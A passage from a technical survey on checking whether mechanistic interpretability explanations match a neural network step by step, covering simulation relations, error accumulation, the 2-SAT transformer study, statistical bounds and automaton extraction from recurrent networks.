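eᵢ ≤ d( α(fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)), gᵢ(α(xᵢ₋₁)) ) + d( gᵢ(α(xᵢ₋₁)), gᵢ(qᵢ₋₁) ).

The first term on the right is the local error. The second is the earlier mismatch after it has passed through the explanation's own step. If that step multiplies differences by at most a, then eᵢ ≤ a·eᵢ₋₁ + δ, the same recursion as for the rounded one-dimensional system.

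If the readings α(xᵢ) are taken as the network's observations, pairing xᵢ with qᵢ for every input in the domain gives an approximate simulation relation. Its precision is the largest accumulated error. The local errors help find the step where an explanation goes wrong.

### Testing the counting network

The network's behaviour depends on the number of ones and on x₃:

| Ones among x₁ and x₂ | s | y | Program's output |
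|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1·x₃ | 0.1·x₃ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.1·x₃ | 1 − 0.1·x₃ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 + 0.1·x₃ | −0.1·x₃ | 0 |

In every row, s differs from the count by 0.1·x₃, and y differs from the program's output by the same amount. Since x₃ is at most 1, the relation holds with precision 0.1 at the hidden step and at the output. If x₃ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean error is 0.05 at both.

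Each of the two steps has a local error of up to 0.1, but the accumulated error at the output is 0.1, not 0.2, because the program rounds. It gives the same answer for a count of 1.07 as for a count of 1, so the second term in the inequality is zero. An explanation with discrete states can absorb small errors in this way until a reading crosses the boundary between two states.

An input of x₃ = 6 crosses that boundary. The network then computes counts of 0, 1 and 2 as 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6, and its outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6. The error is 0.6 at both steps, so the relation with precision 0.1 no longer holds. If a user treats every output above 0.5 as a 1, the network and the program give different answers whenever the count is 0 or 1. The program is a good explanation of the network on its stated domain, but the same claim without the domain would be false.

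The test must also compare intermediate states, because a score based only on outputs cannot distinguish programs that have the same outputs. Consider a rival program that computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs its absolute value. Its outputs match those of the counting program, so its output error is also at most 0.1. For a given x₃, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same s, but the rival's hidden state is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Since α assigns a single value to each s, that value must differ from at least one of these hidden states by at least 1. The rival therefore fails at the hidden step by a wide margin under every choice of α.

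### Explanatory faithfulness and its relatives

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the requirement that intermediate states match "explanatory faithfulness." They regard the network's own computation as an implicit explanation, which the researcher tries to recover. Each stage of an explanation should correspond to a layer, so that the researcher can locate that stage in the network.

Their definition asks for a close match at each layer but leaves the researcher to choose a translation and a distance. A count, for example, can't be compared with a vector of 768 numbers until one is translated into the other's terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address the distance elsewhere in their paper, arguing that one can only interpret a network at a given precision and under a given metric. The right precision depends on the purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a more exact explanation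 than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. The commuting-square test makes both choices explicit by specifying a translation α, a distance d and a tolerance.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing such a test directly. It requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it explains, within a tolerance ε under a chosen metric. This reconstruction goes from the explanation back to the network, whereas α goes from the network to the explanation. Depending on the metric, this requirement can be stricter, because α can ignore most of an activation vector while a reconstruction may have to recover the whole component.

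Gauderis and colleagues also argue that their condition covers behavioural faithfulness, since components that match will together reproduce the whole. That is true if the match is exact. If the condition allows some error in each component, the errors can compound, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) points out about its own condition on individual components. A test therefore has to bound the accumulated error as well as the error in each component.

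Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, allow error only in the output. They call an interpretation η-faithful if it is a causal abstraction of the circuit and its output is within η of the circuit's. They do not assume a distance measure for the interpretation's variables, because researchers often give these variables symbolic values. The definition therefore applies widely, but it cannot express that an intermediate state is slightly wrong.

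Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shares the concern that when researchers replace parts of a network with sparse approximations, the replacements may reach the same result by a different mechanism. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) also uses bisimulation, but applies it to models of an agent's world, to simplify the simulated environments in which developers test AI agents. It does not use bisimulation to check explanations of circuits.

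### Worst case or average

A simulation relation covers every pair of related states, so its precision is a worst-case figure, but circuit researchers mostly report averages. For example, Shi and colleagues define their faithfulness score as an expected value over a dataset.

The choice between mean and worst error matters most when failures are rare. Suppose x₃ is 6 on one input in a thousand and uniform between 0 and 1 on the rest. The mean error rises from 0.05 to about 0.051, while the worst error rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Different error patterns can also have the same mean of 0.05. If every reading is off by 0.05, rounding removes the error, but if one reading in twenty is off by 1 and the rest are exact, the explanation has the wrong state on 5% of inputs.

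An average is still more useful for some purposes. A single strange input can make the worst case useless as a summary of ordinary behaviour. Researchers can also estimate an average from a sample, which gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

A test can combine averaging with taking the worst case. For each intervention, *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) compares the probability distributions produced by the two routes around a square of causal models, and it takes the largest gap as the overall error. For a circuit, a researcher could similarly average over irrelevant variation in the wording of a prompt and take the worst case over the tasks that the explanation is meant to cover.

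In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show that a circuit can match its network on sampled inputs but not on nearby ones. They searched for circuits in image-recognition networks by deleting components one at a time, as long as the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the network's. One version of the search checked this on sampled inputs. Another used a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to check every point in a small region around the inputs. On images of handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits from the sampled search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. On three other datasets, the figure was between 9.5% and 46.5%. All the circuits from the verified search stayed within the tolerance, and they were somewhat larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for the digits, compared with 12.6 from the sampled search.

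These guarantees apply only to outputs. To test an explanation step by step, the verifier would also have to bound the error in α's reading at each intermediate point.

### The rest of the network as a disturbance

In the counting network, x₃ stands for everything the explanation leaves out. The test treats x₃ as a disturbance in the control theory sense, so the relation must hold for every value x₃ can take.

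Patching instead overwrites the parts a circuit omits. If a researcher sets x₃ to 0, the network agrees perfectly with the program, but the intact network can still deviate by 0.1, so the score describes a modified network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) similarly criticises current practice because replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. It reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new data. This happened with three different metrics.

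Control theorists have a relation for systems of interacting components, which *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) calls disturbance bisimulation. The relation treats the states of a component's neighbours as disturbances. It has a tolerance ε for the component's own state and further tolerances for mismatches in the inputs from its neighbours. An engineer can therefore approximate each component separately and still relate the whole system to the combined approximations.

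In a transformer, the size of the disturbance depends on what α reads. Suppose α reads a number from an activation vector x by taking its dot product with a fixed direction w. If the omitted attention heads and MLPs in a layer add a vector r, they shift the reading by w·r. An omitted component can therefore write a large vector without disturbing the reading, if that vector is orthogonal to w. Later layers may still convert that vector into something that α does read, so a small shift in one layer doesn't guarantee a small shift in the next.

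The researcher also has to decide which values the omitted parts may take. Hadad and colleagues let these parts take any combination of values that occurs on some input in a chosen region. Of the circuits they found by patching with zeros, 38% to 58% passed this test, depending on the dataset. Of those found by patching with means, 33% to 63% passed.

One of their toy examples shows how much the allowed combinations of values matter. A network outputs the exclusive-or (⊕) of six parts: x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The last five always cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit containing only the first part is right if the omitted parts all take their values from any one input, because they still cancel. But if each omitted part can vary independently, one copy of x₁ may be 1 while the other is 0, and the circuit can give the wrong answer.

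Enlarging the circuit can also make it fail. If it includes one copy of x₁ but omits the other, the omitted copy may take its value from a different input, and the two may no longer cancel. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful if the omitted parts can take every mixture of values from different inputs and these inputs cover the whole domain. Many circuits that pass under a narrower range will fail this stricter condition.

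A wider range is safer but gives a weaker result. If x₃ could be anything from 0 to 6, the counting program would have a precision of 0.6, and the relation would not separate a count of 0 from a count of 1.

### When the steps do not line up

So far, each step of the network has matched one step of the explanation, but this is rarely true of real networks. Gauderis and colleagues point out that layers need not coincide with meaningful units of computation. Some circuits extend over several layers, and a computation can often be rewritten with more or fewer layers.

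Compiler researchers solved a similar problem, because one line of a program often becomes several machine instructions. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) uses several kinds of simulation. A "plus" simulation matches one move of the first system with one or more moves of the second. A "star" simulation also allows no move, provided that some measure strictly decreases each time, so that one system can't run forever while the other stands still. An "option" simulation, which allows one move or none, suits a deep network with a short explanation. Most layers then match no move, and the measure is the number of layers left before the explanation's next step. Such a measure always exists for a network of fixed depth, but it may not exist for a language model that generates tokens until it produces a stop token.

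Waiting works only if α's reading stays valid in the meantime. A network may overwrite an old state gradually over three layers, and the middle layer may not correspond under α to either the old state or the new one. The researcher can then treat the three layers as one step and compare states only at its start and end. Merging layers makes the test less demanding, and if the whole network is a single step, the test compares only outputs.

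The network may also finish the same step at different layers for different words in a sentence. No single layer boundary then marks the end of the step, so the researcher can instead cut the network's graph along any line that separates finished computations from unfinished ones, and let α read from several layers.

Steps are easier to choose in recurrent networks. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic by moving around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Reading and writing one symbol is a natural step, and the same α can be used at every step. As with the counter modulo 4, a single set of checks can then cover inputs of every length.

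Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state controllers from the trained networks and proved them equivalent to the target algorithms. To prove the same about the neural controllers themselves, they had to add assumptions about stability, which they supported with experiments. Because the number of steps is unlimited, some mechanism must stop even very small local errors from building up.

### What to report

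A single number is not enough to judge an explanation by this test. The same precision can be impressive on a wide domain and trivial on a narrow one. For the counting network, a full report would look like this:

| Item | Counting network |
|---|---|
| Domain | All pairs of bits; x₃ from 0 to 1 |
| Steps | Inputs to s; s to y |
| Abstraction map α | Drops x₃; reads s as the count and y as the output |
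| Distance | Absolute difference |
| Observations | Count and output |
| Omitted parts | x₃, which shifts the count by at most 0.1 |
| Local error, worst case (mean) | 0.1 (0.05) at each step |
| Accumulated error, worst case (mean) | 0.1 (0.05) at the hidden step and at the output |
| Evidence | Algebra, for the whole domain |

The means assume that x₃ is uniform. How serious an error is depends on the distance between the explanation's states. Neighbouring counts differ by 1, so a reading becomes ambiguous when it is off by 0.5, and an error of 0.1 is a fifth of that. For comparison, a crude program that always gives a count of 1 has an error of up to 1.1 at the hidden step.

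The last row of the table matters because proofs and samples support different claims. For the counting network, a proof using a few lines of algebra covers infinitely many inputs. In trained transformers, researchers have so far mostly measured such errors on samples of inputs.

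## Testing every step of an explanation in small transformers

The published experiment closest to a simulation test studied a small transformer that solves logic puzzles. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues wrote a program to describe the network, then compared the program's intermediate states and output with the network's. The final version of the paper, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

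Palumbo and colleagues took their criteria from abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs by running them on coarse descriptions of their data. For example, an analyser that tracks only signs can determine that a negative number times a positive number is negative without knowing either number. If the program adds the two numbers instead, the analyser has to return "unknown", because its results must hold for every possible run. The researchers relax this requirement by letting explanations give a definite state at each step that only has to be right for most inputs.

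### Four axioms

As before, xᵢ is the network's activation after i steps, qᵢ is the state of the explanation after running by itself for i steps, and αᵢ is the abstraction map. The axioms also use a concretization map γᵢ, which turns a state of the explanation back into an activation from which the network can continue. Rᵢ is the rest of the network after step i, so Rᵢ(xᵢ) is the network's ordinary output. For inputs drawn from the domain, each equation below must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε.

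| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(xᵢ) = qᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)) = gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(qᵢ)) = Rᵢ(xᵢ) |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) = Rᵢ(xᵢ) |

Prefix equivalence compares the network and the explanation after both have run from the input. Component equivalence compares a single step, with the explanation starting from the network's state. Under the replaceability axioms, the output should stay the same when the explanation's state is written into the network and the network runs to the end. The slides for *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* describe the common idea as interleaving, meaning that a computation should give the same result if it switches between the network and the explanation along the way.

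Component equivalence requires the commuting square from the previous section to hold exactly, rather than within a tolerance, on all but a fraction ε of inputs. It is therefore a probabilistic version of the condition on moves in a simulation relation. Here ε is a probability, whereas the precision of an approximate simulation relation is a distance, so an explanation that satisfies the axiom can still be badly wrong on that fraction of inputs.

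The counting network shows why the equivalence axioms are needed. Suppose α rounds s to the nearest whole number, and outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0. The counting program then satisfies all four axioms without exceptions. The rival program, which computes x₁ − x₂ and takes the absolute value, satisfies both replaceability axioms just as well if γ maps the states 1 and −1 to s = 1 and the state 0 to s = 0. But the rival fails at the hidden step under every α, so it violates both equivalence axioms. If the four pairs of bits are equally likely, it fails on at least a quarter of inputs.

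### From one step to a chain

Component equivalence concerns single steps, but a user of the explanation will run it from start to finish. Palumbo and colleagues connect the two with a union bound. Suppose that the explanation starts in the right state and that each of n steps fails with probability at most ε. On an input where no step fails, the explanation and the translated network state agree after step 1. They then enter step 2 in agreement, so they also leave it in agreement, and the same argument applies up to step n. The chain can go wrong only if at least one step fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

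Pr[ αₙ(xₙ) ≠ qₙ ] ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = nε.

Errors add here because two states either agree exactly or count as a failure, whereas in an unstable control system errors can multiply. Conversely, if prefix equivalence fails with probability at most ε before a step and at most ε after it, component equivalence fails at that step with probability at most 2ε.

The bound is useful only when nε is well below 1. For ε = 0.182, one of the error rates in the 2-SAT study, it gives 0.91 for five steps and 1.092 for six. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative for six or more steps. The true failure rate of such a chain could still be much lower, because the union bound covers the worst case, in which each step fails on different inputs. If six steps failed independently, the chain would fail about 70% of the time, and if they all failed on the same inputs, it would fail only 18.2% of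 the time.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b" and "not a or b", each with two literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Setting both variables to true satisfies "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", but adding "not a or not b" leaves no solution.

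Palumbo and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, or blocks, to answer this question, and it reached 99.76% accuracy. In their explanation, the first block is a parser that turns the sequence of symbols into a list of clauses, and the second is an evaluator that tries various assignments of true and false to the variables. Standard algorithms for 2-SAT instead follow chains of implications from one literal to the next.

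For the evaluator, the explanation's state records which neurons in the second block's hidden layer are on. The researchers wrote two versions of the rule that predicts this. One uses decision trees, which check a series of assignments to see whether each satisfies the formula. The other uses simple disjunctions, which predict that a neuron is on if at least one assignment from that neuron's list satisfies the formula. The table shows 95% confidence upper bounds on the failure rates.

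| Part of the network | Version of the explanation | Intermediate state wrong | Output changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | Clauses, ignoring literal order | 0.0000374 | |
| First block | Clauses, with literal order | 0.849 | |
| Hidden layer | Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Hidden layer | Disjunctions | 0.309 | 0.0029 |

The first two rows describe the same block. The evaluator does not need the order, because "a or b" means the same as "b or a", and an explanation that includes the order adds a detail that α usually cannot recover from the network. A researcher who had tested only the second version might have concluded that the first block is not a parser.

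The figures for the hidden layer are harder to interpret, because one wrong entry makes the whole state wrong. If a state had 30 on–off entries and each were right 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, the state would be wrong on about 19% of inputs. An error of 0.182 could come from small errors on many neurons or large errors on a few. Measuring distance by the share of wrong entries would distinguish a state with one error from a state with ten.

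### When the worse match gets the better score

Which of the two rules for the hidden layer does better depends on the test. Decision trees predict the neurons better than disjunctions do, with an error of 0.182 against 0.309, but replacing the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions changes the output more than four times as often. A researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the disjunctions, even though they give the wrong internal state on about three formulas in ten. Fewer than one in a hundred of those wrong states can have changed the answer.

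A likely reason is that the disjunctions describe a good 2-SAT solver better than they describe this model. If no assignment satisfies a formula, every disjunction leaves its neuron off. If some assignment does, at least one neuron comes on, as long as the lists cover enough assignments. The trees follow the real neurons more closely, presumably including their errors, which can then affect the output.

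The network's own accuracy supports this reading. The network is wrong on 0.24% of formulas, so a program that solved every formula correctly would disagree with it on 0.24% of them, even if the program worked by following implications and had nothing in common with the network internally. The disjunctions' score of at most 0.29% is therefore about what any correct solver would get. When a network is nearly always right, agreement with its output mostly measures whether an explanation solves the task.

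Replaceability scores also depend on γ, which turns the explanation's on–off states back into activations. The output layer adds up contributions from all the hidden neurons, so several moderate activations can together produce the answer "satisfiable", but on–off states discard these strengths. Under the explanation, a single satisfying assignment is enough, so one active neuron should produce that answer. At ordinary strength, it often cannot. Palumbo and colleagues found that single neurons rarely reach an activation of 2 in normal runs, so they used a γ that writes amplified activations. Without amplification, replacement changed the output in up to 24.9% of cases for the trees and 13.5% for the disjunctions.

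Amplification thus reduced the disjunctions' error by a factor of more than 40 while the explanation stayed the same. Amplification is defensible if the question is whether the later layers treat "on" as evidence for "satisfiable". But it puts the network in states it seldom enters by itself, so the low error is weaker evidence about ordinary runs. Component equivalence avoids this problem because it only uses activations that the network itself has produced.

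### What a sample can establish

Palumbo and colleagues report one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use the number of observed failures to set an upper limit on the true failure rate. If k of N independent trials fail, the 95% bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. At any higher failure rate, that probability would be lower.

With no failures, the calculation takes one line. If the true rate is p, all N trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

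p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If the parser makes no mistakes on the N = 80,000 formulas in the test set, p is 0.0000374. The first block has this value, so the parser made no mistakes in the test. The value depends only on the number of formulas, and a test without mistakes on twice as many would have halved it. It still allows up to 37 failures per million formulas.

More data would barely lower the bound for the hidden layer. If 18% of 80,000 formulas fail, the bound is about 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate. The gap between 0.182 and 0.309 is therefore far too large to be due to sampling error, and so is the gap in the opposite direction between 0.0128 and 0.0029.

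No other statistical method could certify a flawless step with fewer trials. He and colleagues prove that any procedure that is sure to establish a true claim at 95% confidence needs at least log(20)/D trials on average, where D is the information each trial gives for distinguishing the real system from the nearest one for which the claim is false. If a step never fails and the claim is that its failure rate is below p, then D = −log(1 − p), and the formula gives the same N as the Clopper–Pearson calculation. Claims that are true by only a small margin need more trials. In tests of circuits in recurrent networks and language models, He and colleagues found that the number of trials grew with the inverse square of the gap between a circuit's score and the required threshold.

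Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up in the same way as the steps' failure rates. For the path from the input to the hidden layer, the union bound gives a failure rate of at most 0.0000374 + 0.182, or about 0.182, but the confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%. To keep 95% confidence for a chain of n steps, a researcher can compute each bound at an error level of 0.05/n.

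The bounds also hold only if the researcher fixed N in advance. Someone who checks the results after every hundred trials and stops when they look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes replacing the usual intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. After 80,000 trials without a failure, the simplest version limits the failure rate only to about 0.013, compared with 0.0000374 for the fixed-sample bound. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

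Asiaee also allows the researcher to search for failures deliberately. Once some interventions have exposed errors, the researcher can sample similar ones more often and give each a correspondingly lower weight, so that the weighted average still estimates the failure rate under the original distribution. But all these methods concern inputs drawn from a distribution. To guarantee a result for every input in a region, researchers need a proof, such as the layer-by-layer error bounds that Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute for sparse replacement networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

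### How rounding can decide the result

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the angle-adding explanation of modular addition on a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. The intermediate states are real numbers, such as sines and cosines, so the researchers had to discretize them by sorting them into bins and counting two values as equal if they fell into the same bin.

For the same network and program, the result depended on how the researchers binned the values. When they chose bins according to how the values affect the later computation, the error bound was 0.000335, which is the bound for zero failures on about 8,940 test pairs. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the bound was 1, meaning that practically every pair failed.

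Rounding is so harsh because nearby numbers can fall into different bins. Suppose the network and the program differ by 0.01 on each of 50 values, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Each pair then has about a 10% chance of being split between two bins. If these chances are independent, at least one pair is split on 99.5% of inputs. An approximate simulation relation compares the values directly, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept all 50.

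Choosing bins by their downstream effect also makes sense, since differences that don't affect the rest of the network should not count against an explanation. But the bins could become so coarse that the test compares only outputs. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the bins on separate data and reporting how many distinct states remain.

This network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher could run the program and the network on all of them instead of sampling. The result would be a proof for the whole domain, given the chosen maps and bins.

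### Partial versions in later work

No published study appears to have applied all four axioms to a large pretrained language model, but two papers from 2026 test parts of them with other methods. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations resemble attention and MLPs. The method first replaces the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, with linear ones. If this replacement is exact, the program has the same outputs as the network, and a linear map recovers the activations of every layer from the program's variables.

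A program that matches the network exactly at every layer is of limited use here, because its size grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sun and Toneva also point out that any circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself. The decompilation method therefore removes parts of the program and replaces others with simple operations. It accepts the shorter program if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's predictions match the network's at every scored position. This often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying a sequence or matching brackets when the networks could handle longer inputs than they saw in training.

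The stepwise guarantee therefore covers only the unreadable program, and the readable one has passed only a behavioural test. Testing the readable program step by step would require few additions to the method. When the method substitutes a simple operation, it already fits a matrix that maps the new variable to the old one, and the remaining mismatch is a local error that researchers could report.

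Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work with larger models but explain only attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict these patterns from the input text, and scored each program by its percentage overlap with the real pattern. The best programs averaged 69% on GPT-2 small and 79% on a Llama model with three billion parameters. Because the programs read the original text, not the previous layer's state, this comparison is closer to prefix equivalence than to component equivalence.

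The researchers also tested replaceability by inserting the programs into the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, deleting the same heads did more damage than replacing them at every fraction of heads they tested. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, there was no difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. The heads replaced before that point contribute so little that almost any harmless substitute would pass this test, so only the overlap score gives evidence that their programs are right.

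## Bisimulations and finite-state models of neural networks

Researchers have computed bisimulations and finite-state models for neural networks, mostly to shrink a network or to check what it has learned. A bisimulation can be valid without explaining anything, because the smaller network may be as hard to understand as the original. To certify an explanation, the relation must link the network to a model whose states a person can name, and it must cover the network's intermediate states as well as its outputs.

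### Merging neurons

In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) defines a bisimulation that groups the neurons within each layer of a feed-forward network. Two neurons can share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

The individual weights from a group can differ as long as their totals match. Suppose two neurons form a group, and one neuron in the next layer receives weights of 1 and 3 from them while another receives 2 and 2. Whenever the grouped neurons have the same activation v, both later neurons receive 4v from them. If the later neurons' biases, activation functions and total weights from other groups also match, a single neuron with an incoming weight of 4 from this group can replace them.

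The function α maps a layer's activations to one value per group. Prabhakar proves that, with this α, the commuting square between the original and merged layers holds exactly. It holds at every layer for every possible input, as long as the input neurons stay separate. Checking the condition takes one pass over the weights and no test inputs. A simple algorithm finds the smallest merged network by starting with large groups and splitting them until the condition holds.

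The relation is therefore stepwise, but it only certifies a smaller network, whose states are still lists of unnamed numbers. This could be a first step towards an explanation, since neurons in the same group need only one description. However, Prabhakar calls the condition "syntactic", because it depends on the weights and not on what the neurons do on a given domain. For example, if two inputs always have the same value on the domain, a neuron that reads one and a neuron that reads the other will always agree, but the condition puts them in different groups. It also separates two ReLU neurons if one always has twice the activation of the other.

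Few neurons in a trained network are likely to satisfy the exact condition, so Prabhakar also defines a relaxed version in which biases and total weights within a group may differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, neurons with total incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge. The merged neuron can take either weight, so more than one merged network is possible. There may also be no single best grouping. If a third neuron's total weight is within 0.2 of the second's but not of the first's, the second can merge with either one, but all three cannot merge.

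The relaxed version introduces errors, which later layers can amplify. If the merged network's activations are within ε of the original ones before a layer, they are within ε′ after it, where

ε′ = aε + b.

The factor a is the product of the activation function's Lipschitz constant (the most by which the function can multiply a difference between inputs, which is 1 for ReLU), the width of the previous layer and the largest absolute weight. The term b is the local error from merging, which is proportional to δ and grows with the number of groups and the size of the activations.

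This is the same recursion as for the rounded one-dimensional system, but a is usually far above 1. For a width of 100, weights of up to 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a is 10, so ten layers multiply an initial error by 10¹⁰. Prabhakar's bound for a whole network starts from zero error, but the proof doubles the error at each layer to allow for differences within groups. The growth factor is then 2a, and after k layers the bound is

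b·((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

(The printed formula has 2/a in place of the first 2a, which does not match the derivation.) For ten layers with a = 10, the bound is about 5.4 × 10¹¹ times b. To guarantee an output error below 0.1, b would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

The real error may be far smaller than the bound, which assumes that every weight has the largest allowed size and that all errors add up in the same direction. If 100 errors of similar size had independent random signs, they would mostly cancel, and with weights of 0.1 their weighted sum would typically be about as large as a single error (0.1 × √100 = 1). The error would then stay roughly constant from layer to layer, apart from the newly added b. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it is unclear how close trained networks come to either case.

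### Certifying a compressed network

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, define the bisimulation error between a network and its compressed version as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs over all inputs in a chosen set. Because they compare only the final outputs, they don't need to add up layer-by-layer bounds.

To bound the error, they join the two networks into one that sends the same input through both, with no connections between them. If the compressed network has fewer layers, extra layers hold its values unchanged until the larger network finishes. A last layer subtracts one output from the other. A verifier then computes a set that contains every output the joint network can produce, and the largest value in that set is an upper bound on the error.

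In one example, Xiang and Shao generated a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons to imitate it. They computed an error of 26.12. The error is in the units of the network's single output, so its meaning depends on how much that output varies. If the outputs ranged over 10,000 units, an error of 26.12 would be about 0.3% of the range. If they ranged over 20 units, a constant in the middle of the range would be a better approximation, with an error of at most 10. A random network also has no task to determine how much error is acceptable.

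Their second experiment has such a task and uses 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The compressed versions had errors between 0.0013 and 0.1838. Xiang and Shao tried to prove a safety property of each original network by proving it for the compressed one, with a safety margin as wide as the error. This worked for 18 networks, all with errors below 0.03, including one with an error of 0.025. Of the other nine, three were unsafe. The remaining six were safe, but their errors, which were all above 0.03 and included one of 0.037, made the margin too wide for a proof.

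Despite its name, this bisimulation error measures only behavioural faithfulness. The compressed network in the first example learned from input-output pairs, so its hidden neurons need not correspond to those of the original. An engineer can use the error to justify replacing one network with another, but it provides no information about how either works.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

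A finite automaton is closer to an explanation because it has a limited number of states, which often have a plain meaning, such as "an odd number of ones so far". Recurrent networks are a natural place to look for automata because they update a single state vector after each symbol.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each coordinate of the state vector into equal intervals and treated each resulting cell as a state. This grid abstraction becomes impractical for large networks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Omlin and Giles used networks with eight hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on larger networks. Even with only two intervals per coordinate, the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds the search was still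 incomplete and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

Weiss and colleagues instead began with a single cell and split it only when necessary. They combined this with L*, an algorithm published by Angluin in 1987 that learns an automaton from examples and corrections. The procedure has three steps:

1. L* proposes an automaton based on which strings the network accepts.
2. The current cells define a second automaton. To find where a cell leads on each symbol, the procedure runs the network from one state vector in that cell.
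3. A search explores both automata in parallel. If they disagree about a string, the network's own answer settles which of them is wrong. Either L* receives the string as a counterexample, or the procedure splits a cell.

During the search, the procedure pairs each cell with a state of the proposed automaton. If a cell would need to be paired with two different states, there is a conflict, and the procedure has to correct one of the automata. This pairing rule closely resembles the condition on moves in a simulation relation, with an α that maps each vector to the state paired with its cell. However, the procedure uses a single vector to determine the moves of a whole cell, and other vectors in that cell may move elsewhere. As Weiss and colleagues note, agreement between the two automata therefore does not guarantee that either one is equivalent to the network.

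The method worked well when a small automaton existed. For networks trained on seven standard test languages, it recovered each correct automaton in under two seconds. For networks trained on random languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Across a wider set of random languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on in 36 of 54 runs.

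Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do at unlimited depth. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The search eventually found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but accepted the invalid address "25.net". The last automaton extracted from it had 134 states and was little better than chance.

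The returned automaton is an explanation with few states, but the evidence for it is behavioural, since L* uses only the network's accept-or-reject answers. A researcher could test it step by step by keeping the final cells as part of α and checking whether every vector that reaches a cell, not just one, moves to a cell with the correct partner.

### Testing for states in language models

Transformers don't carry a single state vector from one symbol to the next, so it is less clear where an automaton's state would be. Some researchers therefore test for states while treating the transformer as a black box. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), for example, describes work from 2024 that extracted automata from transformers this way.

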